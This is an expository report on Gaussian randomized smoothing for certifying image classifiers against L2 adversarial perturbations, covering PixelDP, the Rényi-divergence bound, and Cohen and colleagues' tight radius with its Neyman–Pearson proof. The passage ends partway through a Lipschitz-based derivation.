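# Gaussian randomized smoothing: the L2 robustness certificate and its limits in high dimension

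## Robustness certificates and the first noise-based guarantees, to 2018

Randomized smoothing builds classifiers whose predictions provably stay the same under small adversarial changes to the input. It takes an ordinary classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, runs it on many copies of an image with different random noise added to each, and returns the most common label. When one label wins this vote by a wide margin, a theorem gives a distance within which no change to the image can make another label win. With Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value by an independent draw from a normal distribution, that distance is Euclidean (L2).

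*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) proved the first noise-based robustness guarantee, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proved a stronger one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) found the exact distance that Gaussian noise guarantees. In 2020 several groups proved that if the attacker may alter every pixel and the proof uses only the shares of the vote, no choice of noise can guarantee robustness to large changes per pixel on large images.

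### Adversarial perturbations and L_p balls

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input so that a classifier labels it differently. In the best-known example, reproduced in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022), a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after noise too faint to see is added. Visible changes can work too. A few stickers on a stop sign can lead a network to label it as some other sign, even though a driver can still read it easily. Keeping the network secret is poor protection, because perturbations that work against one network often work against another trained on the same data.

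To prove anything about such changes one has to fix what "small" means. The usual measure is an L_p norm. For a perturbation v with coordinates v₁, …, v_d, and p at least 1,

‖v‖_p = (|v₁|^p + … + |v_d|^p)^(1/p).

At p = 2 the L_p norm is Euclidean length. As p grows the largest coordinate dominates, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. The dimension d is the number of coordinates, which is 3,072 for the small colour images of CIFAR-10. ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, has 150,528 coordinates per picture at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. The L_p ball of radius r around an image x contains every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ r, and an attack of size r succeeds if it finds an x′ in that ball that the classifier labels differently from x.

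This report uses pixel values from 0 to 1, although image files usually store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation of L2 length 1 could change one pixel by the full 255 levels, ten pixels by 80 levels each, a hundred by 25 each, or a thousand by 8 each.

Norm balls are a convenient but narrow model of an attacker. Rotating an image by a few degrees can move it far in L2 distance, though a person still recognizes it easily. Lecuyer and colleagues set aside attacks that a norm does not capture, as does nearly all work on smoothing.

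### Surviving attacks and proving that none can succeed

Most early defences were empirical. Researchers trained a network, attacked it with the methods of the day and reported how often it resisted. These defences have a poor record. Model distillation, which trains a network on the outputs of another, seemed to work until Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke it, and Lecuyer and colleagues list several others that were broken within months of publication. The main exception was adversarial training, which attacks the network during training and adds the successful perturbations to the training set. In theory, it should use the worst perturbation of each training image. Finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for common networks, so in practice the training uses whatever perturbation an attack finds, which doesn't guarantee that any individual prediction is robust.

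A failed attack does not show whether the ball contains no adversarial example or the attack was too weak to find one. Randomness in the defence makes this problem worse. The strongest attacks follow the gradient of the network's error, and noise makes that gradient erratic, so a weak defence can look strong. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over 20 draws of noise at every step when they attacked their own system.

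A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same label to an input x and to every point less than a distance R from x, where R is called the certified radius. The proof covers attacks not yet invented and attackers who know every weight in the network, but it does not establish that the label is correct. For a whole test set, researchers report certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, the accuracy that remains under the strongest possible attack using perturbations smaller than r. Accuracy under an actual attack of this kind is an upper bound, since a stronger attack might reduce it further.

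By 2018 researchers had two families of certificates for neural networks, but neither had worked on a network expressive enough for ImageNet. Exact methods translate the network into logical or mixed-integer constraints, and a solver then determines whether the ball around an input contains an adversarial example. Cohen and colleagues put the limit of these methods at about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values that a network computes), and then only for networks trained in a way that reduced their expressive power. Conservative methods are faster, but they can fail to certify a ball that contains no adversarial example. They enclose everything the network could compute on the ball in a larger and simpler set, by relaxing the constraints or by working through the network layer by layer, and they issue a certificate only if everything in that set gives the same label. They also depended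 on the details of the architecture, and some could not handle batch normalization, a standard component of image networks. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, who built one of the leading conservative methods, conceded that parts of it would be "completely infeasible" on ImageNet.

### A vote over noisy copies

Smoothing avoids the analysis of the network altogether. Call the ordinary network the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the label that f gives most often when one adds noise to the input:

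g(x) = the label c with the largest P[f(x + noise) = c], where the noise follows N(0, σ²I).

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate and is the same for every input. The top-class probability p_A is the probability that f gives a noisy copy of the input the most likely label, and the runner-up probability p_B is the probability that it gives the second most likely label.

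Suppose f classifies 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph of a stop sign, labeling 990 "stop" and 10 "yield". Then g returns "stop", with p_A near 0.99 and p_B near 0.01. A real certificate has to allow for the error in estimating these probabilities from a sample, but this example treats them as exact for now.

Now an attacker shifts the photograph by a vector of length L. The noisy copies of the altered photograph form a cloud of the same shape with its centre moved by L, and the two clouds largely overlap if L is small compared with σ. The base classifier receives only the noisy copy, so it cannot treat a point differently depending on which centre produced it. The vote can therefore change only as much as the two clouds differ.

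One can put a number on this. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of that function, so that Φ(2.326) = 0.99 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. For two Gaussian clouds with noise level σ and centres L apart, it equals

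2Φ(L/2σ) − 1.

Shifting the input changes any label's share of the vote by at most the total variation distance between the original and shifted noise distributions. The winning label therefore stays the same as long as p_A − p_B exceeds twice that distance. In the stop-sign example, the gap is 0.98, so the distance can rise to 0.49, which gives a certified radius of about 1.32σ. The argument is crude because it uses only the gap between the two shares, but the certificate is valid and a useful baseline for the two published in 2018.

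### PixelDP: a certificate from differential privacy

Lecuyer and colleagues, at Columbia University, came to the problem from data privacy. Differential privacy is a property of randomized computations on databases: altering one record must not alter the distribution of the output by much. A computation A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of outputs,

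P[A(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

They observed that an image can be treated as the database and its pixels as the records. Two images within a given L_p distance replace the two neighbouring databases, and the inequality then limits how much an attacker can change the output of a noisy classifier. They called the method PixelDP.

The noise comes from a standard tool, the Gaussian mechanism. If one adds Gaussian noise to an image at level

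σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · L/ε, with ε at most 1,

then the noisy image satisfies the inequality for every change of L2 length up to L. A second standard fact, the post-processing property, carries the guarantee through the network: whatever one computes from a private output, without going back to the original data, is private with the same ε and δ. The network may have any architecture and any number of layers.

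The rest is a comparison of worst cases. Take an altered image x′ within distance L of x. By the inequality, the probability of the original winner at x′ is at least (p_A − δ)/e^ε, and the probability of any other label is at most e^ε · p_B + δ. The winner keeps its place if the lower figure for it exceeds the upper figure for its rivals, which rearranges to

p_A > e^(2ε) · p_B + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

To get the largest radius for a given σ, make δ as large as this condition permits, solve the noise formula for L, and search over ε. Cohen and colleagues write the result in closed form:

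R = max over ε of σε / √(2 ln[1.25(1 + e^ε) / (p_A − e^(2ε) · p_B)]),

where ε may not exceed 1 or ½ ln(p_A/p_B). For the stop sign the best choice is ε = 1. That allows δ to reach (0.99 − 0.074)/3.718, or about 0.246, and the radius is about 0.55σ.

A δ of 0.246 would be too large to protect anyone's data, because in privacy work δ is roughly the chance that the protection fails. A robustness certificate remains valid with a δ this large because the scores lie between 0 and 1. Such failures can therefore shift a label's expected score by at most δ, and the condition above already accounts for that shift. If one could compute the expected scores exactly, the certificate would hold with certainty.

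As implemented, PixelDP differs from the plain vote only in averaging the network's softmax scores instead of counting winning labels. These scores are the numbers between 0 and 1 that a network assigns to all the labels. PixelDP's theorem also covers counting, since a vote is a score of 1 for one label and 0 for the rest. On CIFAR-10, counting gave higher certified accuracy but slightly lower accuracy under actual attacks. Certified accuracy rose partly because counting pushes the averages further apart and partly because counts allow tighter confidence intervals.

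### The first certified ImageNet classifier

Cohen and colleagues, whose paper made smoothing famous, credit Lecuyer's group at Columbia with the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet. The group avoided training a large network from scratch by placing a small autoencoder in front of Inception-v3, which Google had already trained on ImageNet. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input and can learn to remove noise as it does so. The group added noise after the autoencoder's first layer and limited that layer's sensitivity so that a change in the image could not grow before the noise was added. They then fine-tuned the combined network for 20,000 steps. Because of the post-processing property, Inception-v3 needed no separate analysis.

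Lecuyer and colleagues set the noise in each version for a particular attack size, called its design radius. Without protection, Inception-v3 labelled 77.5% of test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 68.3% with a design radius of 0.1, 57.7% with 0.3, and 37.7% with 1.0. They certified 59% accuracy against L2 attacks smaller than 0.09 with the 0.1 version, and 40% against attacks up to 0.2 with the 0.3 version.

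These radii are tiny. An L2 length of 0.09 is a change of about 23 levels out of 255 in a single colour value, in an image with well over a hundred thousand of them. A year later, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at radius 0.5. The same networks withstood a real attack far better than their certificates guaranteed. When Lecuyer and colleagues ran an attack of size 0.5, accuracy fell to 11% on the unprotected network but stayed above 60% on the 0.1 version. The gap between measured and guaranteed robustness may partly reflect a weak attack, but part of it must come from a loose certificate, as the next bound showed.

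PixelDP slows prediction because the expected scores of a large network cannot be computed exactly and have to be estimated from repeated draws of noise. It puts confidence intervals around these estimates, so the certificate holds with a probability that the user chooses, which can be made arbitrarily close to 1 with more draws. Lecuyer and colleagues found that about 300 draws were usually enough to certify a prediction, which took 0.42 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for a single pass.

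### A larger radius from Rényi divergence

Li and colleagues, most of them at Duke University, kept the noise and replaced the privacy inequality with a measure from information theory. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α greater than 1, between distributions Q and P is

D_α(Q‖P) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_P[(Q/P)^α],

where E_P is the average under P. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they part. For two Gaussian clouds with noise level σ and centres L apart it has a simple exact value, αL²/(2σ²).

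The data-processing inequality serves the same purpose here as post-processing did in PixelDP. Under this inequality, applying the same function to two random variables cannot increase the divergence between them. Here the function is the base classifier f. Let P be the distribution of labels that f gives to noisy copies of x, and Q the distribution for x′. The divergence between Q and P is then at most αL²/(2σ²), again for any network.

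What remains is to find how much divergence it takes to unseat the winner. This is a small optimization problem, and Li and colleagues solve it exactly. Among all label distributions in which the original winner no longer leads, the one nearest to P has the top two labels in a tie. Define

q = [½(p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α))]^(1/(1−α)),

which is a kind of average of p_A and p_B. Give both leading labels the weight q, leave every other label at its old probability, and divide by the new total,

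Z = 1 − p_A − p_B + 2q,

so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The divergence from P to this nearest rival works out at −ln Z. As long as αL²/(2σ²) stays below that figure, the winner cannot have changed. Solving for L and choosing the best α gives the certified radius

R = max over α > 1 of σ√(−(2/α) ln Z).

Cohen and colleagues' appendix gives the outer exponent of q in the bound as 1 − α. This appears to be a misprint, because Li and colleagues' own statement and proof have 1/(1 − α).

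For the stop sign, the best order is close to α = 1.4. At that order, q is about 0.039 and Z is about 0.078, so −ln Z is about 2.55. The radius is σ√(2 × 2.55/1.4), about 1.91σ, which is more than three times the PixelDP radius for the same vote and noise. The argument also works for Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. The resulting certificate is in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes.

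The radius depends on the network only through p_A and p_B, so anything that makes the base classifier more stable under noise makes the smoothed classifier more robust. Li and colleagues therefore used stability training, which adds a penalty when the network's output on a noisy image differs from its output on the clean one. Training a network to be stable under random noise is much easier than training it to resist a deliberate attack, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

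In the revised version of their paper, they compared the result with a conservative certificate by Wong, Kolter and two co-authors. On CIFAR-10, at an L2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), the smoothed network had a certified accuracy of 65.6%, against 53.0% for the single network of Wong et al. and 58.7% for their cascade of several networks. Its accuracy on clean images was 80.5%, against 61.2% and 68.8%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the cascade had the higher certified accuracy at radius 1.58, 74.6% against 69.0%, but it classified only 81.4% of clean digits correctly, against 98.9% for the smoothed network.

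### How loose the two bounds are

A robustness guarantee is loose if, for every base classifier with the given vote shares p_A and p_B, the smoothed classifier keeps its label some way beyond the certified radius. It is tight if, for some base classifier with those vote shares, the smoothed classifier changes its label just past that radius. Cohen and colleagues found the tight radius in 2019, and for the stop sign it is 2.33σ.

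The table gives the certified radius under each argument when only two labels receive votes, so that p_B = 1 − p_A.

| p_A | Overlap of the noise clouds | PixelDP (Lecuyer and colleagues) | Rényi (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.77σ | 0.24σ | 0.67σ |
| 0.90 | 1.05σ | 0.39σ | 1.03σ |
| 0.99 | 1.32σ | 0.55σ | 1.91σ |
| 0.999 | 1.35σ | 0.57σ | 2.58σ |

PixelDP certifies a smaller radius than the crude overlap argument in every row. Because its noise formula requires ε ≤ 1, the radius cannot exceed about 0.57σ, even for a unanimous vote. This limit is visible in the published experiments. Lecuyer and colleagues set ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, so a design radius of 0.1 gives σ of about 0.25, and that network cannot certify a radius above about 0.145. On CIFAR-10, they report that the network with design radius 0.3 overtakes the one with 0.1 at a radius of 0.14.

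The Rényi bound grows without limit as p_A approaches 1 and is useful mainly for confident votes. At p_A = 0.80 and 0.90, it too is slightly weaker than the overlap argument.

A loose bound never issues a false certificate, but it requires more noise to certify the same radius, and noise lowers accuracy. To certify a radius of 0.5 from a 99-to-1 vote, the PixelDP bound requires σ of about 0.90, while the Rényi bound requires about 0.26. In Lecuyer and colleagues' ImageNet networks, raising σ from about 0.25 to about 0.76 reduced clean accuracy by more than ten percentage points. More noise also makes the vote less decisive, and the certified radius shrinks as the vote gets closer.

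PixelDP's slack comes from the convenient formula Lecuyer and colleagues used for δ, not from the privacy inequality. At a radius of 0.55σ, the formula gives a δ of 0.246, while the smallest valid value for Gaussian noise is about 0.013. The smallest δ for which the inequality holds at a given ε is called a hockey-stick divergence. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026), which extends smoothing to attacks on training data, singles out these divergences because they characterize tight certificates. Li and colleagues used an exact value for the Gaussian divergence, so their bound has much less slack. Some remains because a Rényi divergence of one order reduces the whole difference between two noise distributions to a single number. Their proof has to hold for every pair of label distributions with that divergence, including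 pairs that no classifier could produce from Gaussian noise.

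## The 2019 theorem: the exact L2 radius under Gaussian noise

The bounds of 2018 left a gap that Cohen and colleagues closed in 2019. Suppose the base classifier f gives noisy copies of x the label c_A with probability at least p_A, and gives them each other label with probability at most p_B, where p_A ≥ p_B. Then the smoothed classifier g returns c_A at x + δ for every perturbation δ with L2 length less than

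R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

That is their Theorem 1. Their Theorem 2 is that nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone.

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the vote into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. The radius is half the distance between the winner and the runner-up on this scale, multiplied by σ. When only two labels receive votes, p_B = 1 − p_A, and R simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A) because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p). That gives 0.84σ for a p_A of 0.80, 1.28σ for 0.90, 2.33σ for 0.99 and 3.09σ for 0.999, each larger than the radius from any of the earlier arguments. The winner does not need a majority; with 40% of the vote against 20% for the runner-up, the radius is 0.29σ.

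The theorem assumes nothing about f, which may itself be random. Cohen and colleagues call this crucial, because it is unclear which regularity assumptions modern deep networks satisfy, if any. The dimension d does not appear in the formula. The radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. This makes sense because Gaussian noise can reach every part of the input space, so p_A = 1 would mean that f returns c_A almost everywhere, and no perturbation could change the smoothed classifier's prediction.

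### The worst classifier for a given shift

Fix one perturbation δ, and write X for a noisy copy of the original input and Y for a noisy copy of the altered one:

X follows N(x, σ²I), and Y follows N(x + δ, σ²I).

The prediction stays c_A if f gives Y the label c_A more often than any other label. We know only how often f gives each label to X, and many classifiers match those frequencies. The proof therefore uses the worst case, which is the classifier that gives Y the label c_A least often among all those that give X that label with probability at least p_A. If c_A is still the most likely label for Y under this classifier, it is also the most likely under f.

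The worst classifier returns c_A on a region of input space that holds at least p_A of the probability of X and as little as possible of the probability of Y. Let μ_X and μ_Y be the densities of X and Y. Including a point z in the region adds probability under X in proportion to μ_X(z) and probability under Y in proportion to μ_Y(z). The worst classifier therefore returns c_A on the points with the smallest ratio μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z), with just enough of them to hold exactly p_A of the probability of X.

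The same reasoning leads a shopper who needs a fixed weight of flour to buy the bags with the lowest price per kilo. The Neyman–Pearson lemma proves that it works for probability distributions.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Let h(z), a number from 0 to 1, be the probability that f returns c_A at the point z. For an ordinary network h is always 0 or 1, but the proof works equally well for a random f. Let S be the set of points at which the ratio is at most some positive threshold t:

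S = {z : μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) ≤ t}.

The first half of the lemma is that if f returns c_A on X at least as often as X falls in S, then the same holds for Y. In symbols, if P[f(X) = c_A] ≥ P[X ∈ S], then P[f(Y) = c_A] ≥ P[Y ∈ S].

The proof compares f with the classifier that returns c_A exactly on S. On Y, the real classifier gains some probability by returning c_A at points outside S, and it loses some by returning other labels at points inside S. The difference is

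P[f(Y) = c_A] − P[Y ∈ S] = ∫ outside S of h·μ_Y − ∫ inside S of (1 − h)·μ_Y.

Outside S the density μ_Y is greater than t·μ_X, so replacing it with t·μ_X can only lower the first integral. Inside S it is at most t·μ_X, so the same replacement can only raise the second integral, which the formula subtracts. Both replacements push the right-hand side down, and therefore

P[f(Y) = c_A] − P[Y ∈ S] ≥ t·(∫ outside S of h·μ_X − ∫ inside S of (1 − h)·μ_X).

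The bracket on the right equals P[f(X) = c_A] − P[X ∈ S], which is nonnegative by assumption. Since t is positive, the left-hand side is also nonnegative, which proves the first half.

The other half limits the votes for a rival label. Now let S be the set where the ratio is at least t. If f returns the rival label on X no more often than X falls in S, then f returns that label on Y no more often than Y falls in S. The proof is the same with the inequalities reversed.

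Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published the result in 1933. In their problem, a statistician has one observation, drawn from either X or Y, and must decide which. Among rules that wrongly answer "Y" with a probability of at most, say, 5%, the one that detects Y most often answers "Y" wherever the ratio μ_Y/μ_X exceeds a threshold. In smoothing, the rule corresponds to a classifier that returns a rival label, and the permitted error rate corresponds to p_B. The best rule's power, meaning its probability of detecting Y, is the largest share of the vote that the rival label could have after the attack.

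### Why the worst regions are half-spaces

Nothing so far depends on the shape of the noise. For Gaussian noise the ratio is

μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) = exp[(‖z − x‖² − ‖z − x − δ‖²)/(2σ²)].

Expanding the second square as ‖z − x‖² − 2δᵀ(z − x) + ‖δ‖² cancels the quadratic terms and leaves

μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) = exp[(2δᵀ(z − x) − ‖δ‖²)/(2σ²)].

Here the inner product δᵀ(z − x) measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. The ratio depends on z only through this quantity and increases with it. The set of points where the ratio is at most t is therefore a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

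The positions of the boundaries follow from the shares of the vote. The winner's worst region is

A = {z : δᵀ(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p_A)},

and the region in which a rival label would gain most is

B = {z : δᵀ(z − x) ≥ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(1 − p_B)}.

The first holds because δᵀ(X − x) is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖δ‖. It therefore has the same distribution as σ‖δ‖Z, where Z is standard normal, which gives P[X ∈ A] = P[Z ≤ Φ⁻¹(p_A)] = p_A. Similarly, P[X ∈ B] = P[Z ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − p_B)] = p_B.

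This step reduces a problem in 150,528 dimensions to one about two bell curves on a line. It also explains why the radius is of the order of σ rather than the noise vector's length. At σ = 0.5, the noise on an ImageNet picture has a typical length of about 194, far larger than any perturbation the theorem covers. But its component along δ has a standard deviation of only 0.5, and in the worst case that component alone determines the label.

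Rose and Oprea describe the Neyman–Pearson argument as the standard way to analyse certificates, but note that it needs a likelihood ratio simple enough to rank the points by hand. In their problem, the noise includes random resampling of the training data. Drawing k examples from n can make the noise distribution a mixture of nᵏ components, and the ratio is then not tractable in general. Gaussian noise on a single input is close to the most favourable case for the argument.

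### Solving for the length of the perturbation

The altered input moves the bell curve along the line. Since Y has its centre at x + δ, the quantity δᵀ(Y − x) behaves like σ‖δ‖Z + ‖δ‖². The probability that Y falls in A is then

P[Y ∈ A] = P[σ‖δ‖Z + ‖δ‖² ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p_A)] = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

For B the shift works in the other direction:

P[Y ∈ B] = P[Z ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − p_B) − ‖δ‖/σ] = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).

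The Neyman–Pearson lemma makes the first figure a floor under the winner's share at x + δ, and the second a ceiling on the share of every rival. So the winner keeps its place whenever the floor is above the ceiling. Because Φ is an increasing function, that happens exactly when

Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ,

and solving for ‖δ‖ gives ‖δ‖ < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is Theorem 1.

The derivation also shows why the crude argument from the overlap of the two noise clouds certifies a smaller radius. That argument subtracts from the winning label's probability the largest loss that the shift could cause for any region, which occurs for a half-space whose boundary lies midway between x and x + δ. For the 99-to-1 stop sign, the overlap argument reaches its limit at a distance of 1.32σ, where this half-space holds only about 75% of the probability of X. It therefore cannot be the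 "stop" region of a classifier with a 99% vote for "stop". The half-space that holds 99% still holds 84% after the shift, so the label does not change.

### A worked example

Take the stop sign again, with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 for "stop" and p_B = 0.01 for "yield". Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326,

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) = 1.163.

The floor and the ceiling give the worst possible vote at any distance from the original photograph.

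| L2 distance from x | Smallest possible share for "stop" | Largest possible share for "yield" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 0.966 | 0.034 |
| 0.50 | 0.908 | 0.092 |
| 0.75 | 0.796 | 0.204 |
| 1.00 | 0.628 | 0.372 |
| 1.163 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1.25 | 0.431 | 0.569 |

As the perturbation grows, the top class's worst-case share of the vote falls slowly at first and then quickly, because the boundary of the worst half-space starts in the thin tail of the Gaussian and ends at its peak. At distance 1.00 the label is still guaranteed, but the top class may have lost about three quarters of its original lead.

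A radius of 1.163 covers any change to a single colour value, but not a full-range change to two values, which has length √2, or about 1.41.

### Why no larger radius is possible

The proof of Theorem 1 assumed the worst about f. Cohen and colleagues proved in Theorem 2 that this worst case can occur, so no proof can certify a larger radius from the same shares. If p_A + p_B ≤ 1, then for every perturbation δ longer than R there is a base classifier that fits the given shares at x and whose smoothed version does not return c_A at x + δ.

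The proof constructs that classifier, f*, which returns c_A on the half-space A, a rival label c_B on the half-space B, and other labels on the slab between them. The condition p_A + p_B ≤ 1 ensures that A and B do not overlap, except perhaps along a shared boundary of probability zero. At x, the shares of c_A and c_B under f* are p_A and p_B, so f* is consistent with the observed vote. At x + δ, the share of c_A equals the floor computed above, and the share of c_B equals the ceiling. Once ‖δ‖ exceeds R, the ceiling is higher than the floor, so c_B has more votes than c_A.

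The condition that p_A and p_B sum to at most 1 does not restrict the theorem. If a lower bound p_A and an upper bound p_B sum to more than 1, p_B can be replaced with 1 − p_A, since no other class can have a higher probability than that. The smaller upper bound gives a larger radius.

f* has to divide the slab, which has probability 1 − p_A − p_B at x, among enough other labels that none of them exceeds p_B. This is always possible if p_A and p_B are the true shares of some classifier, but it can fail if they are only bounds. For example, suppose there are three labels, with a lower bound of 0.5 for the winner and an upper bound of 0.1 for each of the others. The winner's share must then be at least 0.8, so one should raise p_A to 0.8 before using the formula.

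Together, the two theorems determine exactly which perturbations the vote shares guarantee to be harmless. Every δ shorter than R is harmless for every classifier with these shares, and every δ longer than R is harmful for at least one. At length exactly R, f* produces a tie, which the definition of g does not resolve. The set is therefore an L2 ball, even though the argument doesn't assume a norm. It has this shape because Gaussian noise with the same σ on every coordinate is distributed the same way in every direction, so the probability of a half-space at x + δ depends on the length of δ but not its direction.

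A black-box certificate, which uses only the class probabilities under noise, therefore cannot give a larger radius. Certifying a larger radius from the same vote requires further information about f, which later work uses.

### Exact for linear classifiers, but not for every classifier

Theorem 2 shows that the radius is tight in the sense that, for any δ longer than R, there is a classifier f*, chosen to suit that δ, that fails there. This f* fails when the attacker moves in the direction of δ, but moving the opposite way only increases its vote for c_A.

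A user who has already trained a network f wants to know whether a perturbation just beyond R changes the label at a particular input x. Cohen and colleagues show that such a perturbation always exists for two-class linear classifiers but may not exist for other classifiers.

A two-class linear classifier computes wᵀx + b, for a fixed vector w and number b, and returns one label if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Its decision boundary is flat, and the distance from x to the boundary is |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖. Gaussian noise in the input changes wᵀx + b by a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖. Since that variable is as likely to be positive as negative, more than half of the noisy copies fall on the same side of the boundary as x. The smoothed classifier g is therefore identical to the original classifier f (Proposition 3).

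The winner's share is the probability that the noise does not carry x across the boundary:

p_A = Φ(|wᵀx + b|/(σ‖w‖)).

Putting this into R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) gives R = |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖, which is the true distance to the boundary (Proposition 4). Any longer step straight towards the boundary crosses it and changes the label (Proposition 5). The radius does not depend on σ. If x lies at distance 1 from the boundary, the vote is 97.7% with σ = 0.5 and 84.1% with σ = 1, but the certified radius is 1 in both cases. More noise does not by itself increase robustness, because the vote becomes closer and Φ⁻¹(p_A) shrinks by the same factor that σ grows.

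Proposition 6 goes to the opposite extreme. For any small number τ there is a classifier whose smoothed version returns the same label everywhere, while the theorem certifies a radius of only τ at some input. The construction needs a single dimension and σ = 1. Let f return −1 on an interval from −t to t and +1 everywhere else, with

t = −Φ⁻¹(½Φ(τ)).

At the input 0, the noisy copy falls outside the interval with probability 2Φ(−t) = Φ(τ). This is slightly more than one half, so g returns +1 there, and the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(Φ(τ)) = τ. The interval captures the most probability when the noise is centred at 0, so moving the input away from 0 in either direction makes −1 less likely and +1 more likely. The smoothed classifier therefore returns +1 at every point of the line.

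For τ = 0.1 the interval runs from −0.613 to 0.613, and the vote at 0 is 54% for +1 and 46% for −1. No perturbation of any size can change the label, yet the certificate stops at 0.1. It has to, because a linear classifier with the same 54-to-46 vote really would change its label there. (At 0 the base classifier itself returns −1, so smoothing has also changed the label of the very input in question.)

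The inequality in the proof of the Neyman–Pearson lemma becomes an equality only if f returns c_A throughout the half-space and nowhere outside it, apart from sets of probability zero. For any other two-class f, the winner holds more than half of the vote at every point at distance R, so the true radius is strictly larger than the certified one. Among two-class classifiers, the certificate is therefore exact only for linear ones. A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so its smoothed version is robust beyond the radius the certificate can establish.

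### A second proof, from the slope of the smoothed score

A few months after the theorem appeared, two groups independently published a generalization of it. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, presented the generalization as a shorter proof of the radius. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, needed it for a problem other than classification.

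Both rely on Lipschitz functions. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L·r, so L limits how steep the function can be. If a classifier's scores have a known Lipschitz constant, a certificate follows, because the constant limits how fast the winning class's lead can shrink. Ordinary networks are steep, and nobody knows exactly how steep. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks designed to have a small constant, tracks an ordinary image network's lead around one CIFAR-10 picture. The lead falls from 10.2 to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid limit for the whole network, but it is usually far too high.

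Smoothing imposes a limit from outside. Let h be any function of the input with values between 0 and 1, such as the function that is 1 where f returns "stop" and 0 elsewhere. Let ĥ(x) be its average over noisy copies of x. Then

Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz,

however steep or jagged h may be. As Brau and colleagues stress, h need only be measurable, a minimal condition without which the average would have no meaning. The constant depends on the noise level alone.

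The radius follows from applying this result to the winning class, whose ĥ is p_A at x, and to any other class, whose ĥ is at most p_B at x. As the input moves away from x, Φ⁻¹(ĥ) falls by at most 1/σ per unit of distance for the winning class and rises by at most 1/σ for the other class. The gap between the two values is at least Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) at x and shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, so it cannot reach zero before the distance R.

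To prove the Lipschitz property, Salman and colleagues bound the slope of ĥ. Measure distances in units of σ, so that the noise ξ follows N(0, I). The average ĥ(x) is an integral of h against a bell curve centred at x, and to differentiate it one differentiates the bell curve and leaves h alone. That is why jumps in h do no harm. The slope in the direction of a unit vector u comes out as

u·∇ĥ(x) = E[h(x + ξ)(u·ξ)],

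where E denotes the average over the noise. How large can this be if ĥ(x) has a given value p? One has a total weight p to distribute over the noise vectors, with at most full weight on each, and wants the weighted average of u·ξ to be as large as possible. The best choice is to put full weight on the vectors with the largest u·ξ and none on the rest. If some other h did better, it would have to leave weight unused at large values of u·ξ and spend it at smaller ones, and moving that weight back would raise the total.

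So the steepest possible h is once more a half-space, the set where u·ξ ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p). The slope it produces is the integral of s·φ(s) from −Φ⁻¹(p) upwards, where φ is the standard normal density, and this equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Hence

‖∇ĥ(x)‖ ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x))).

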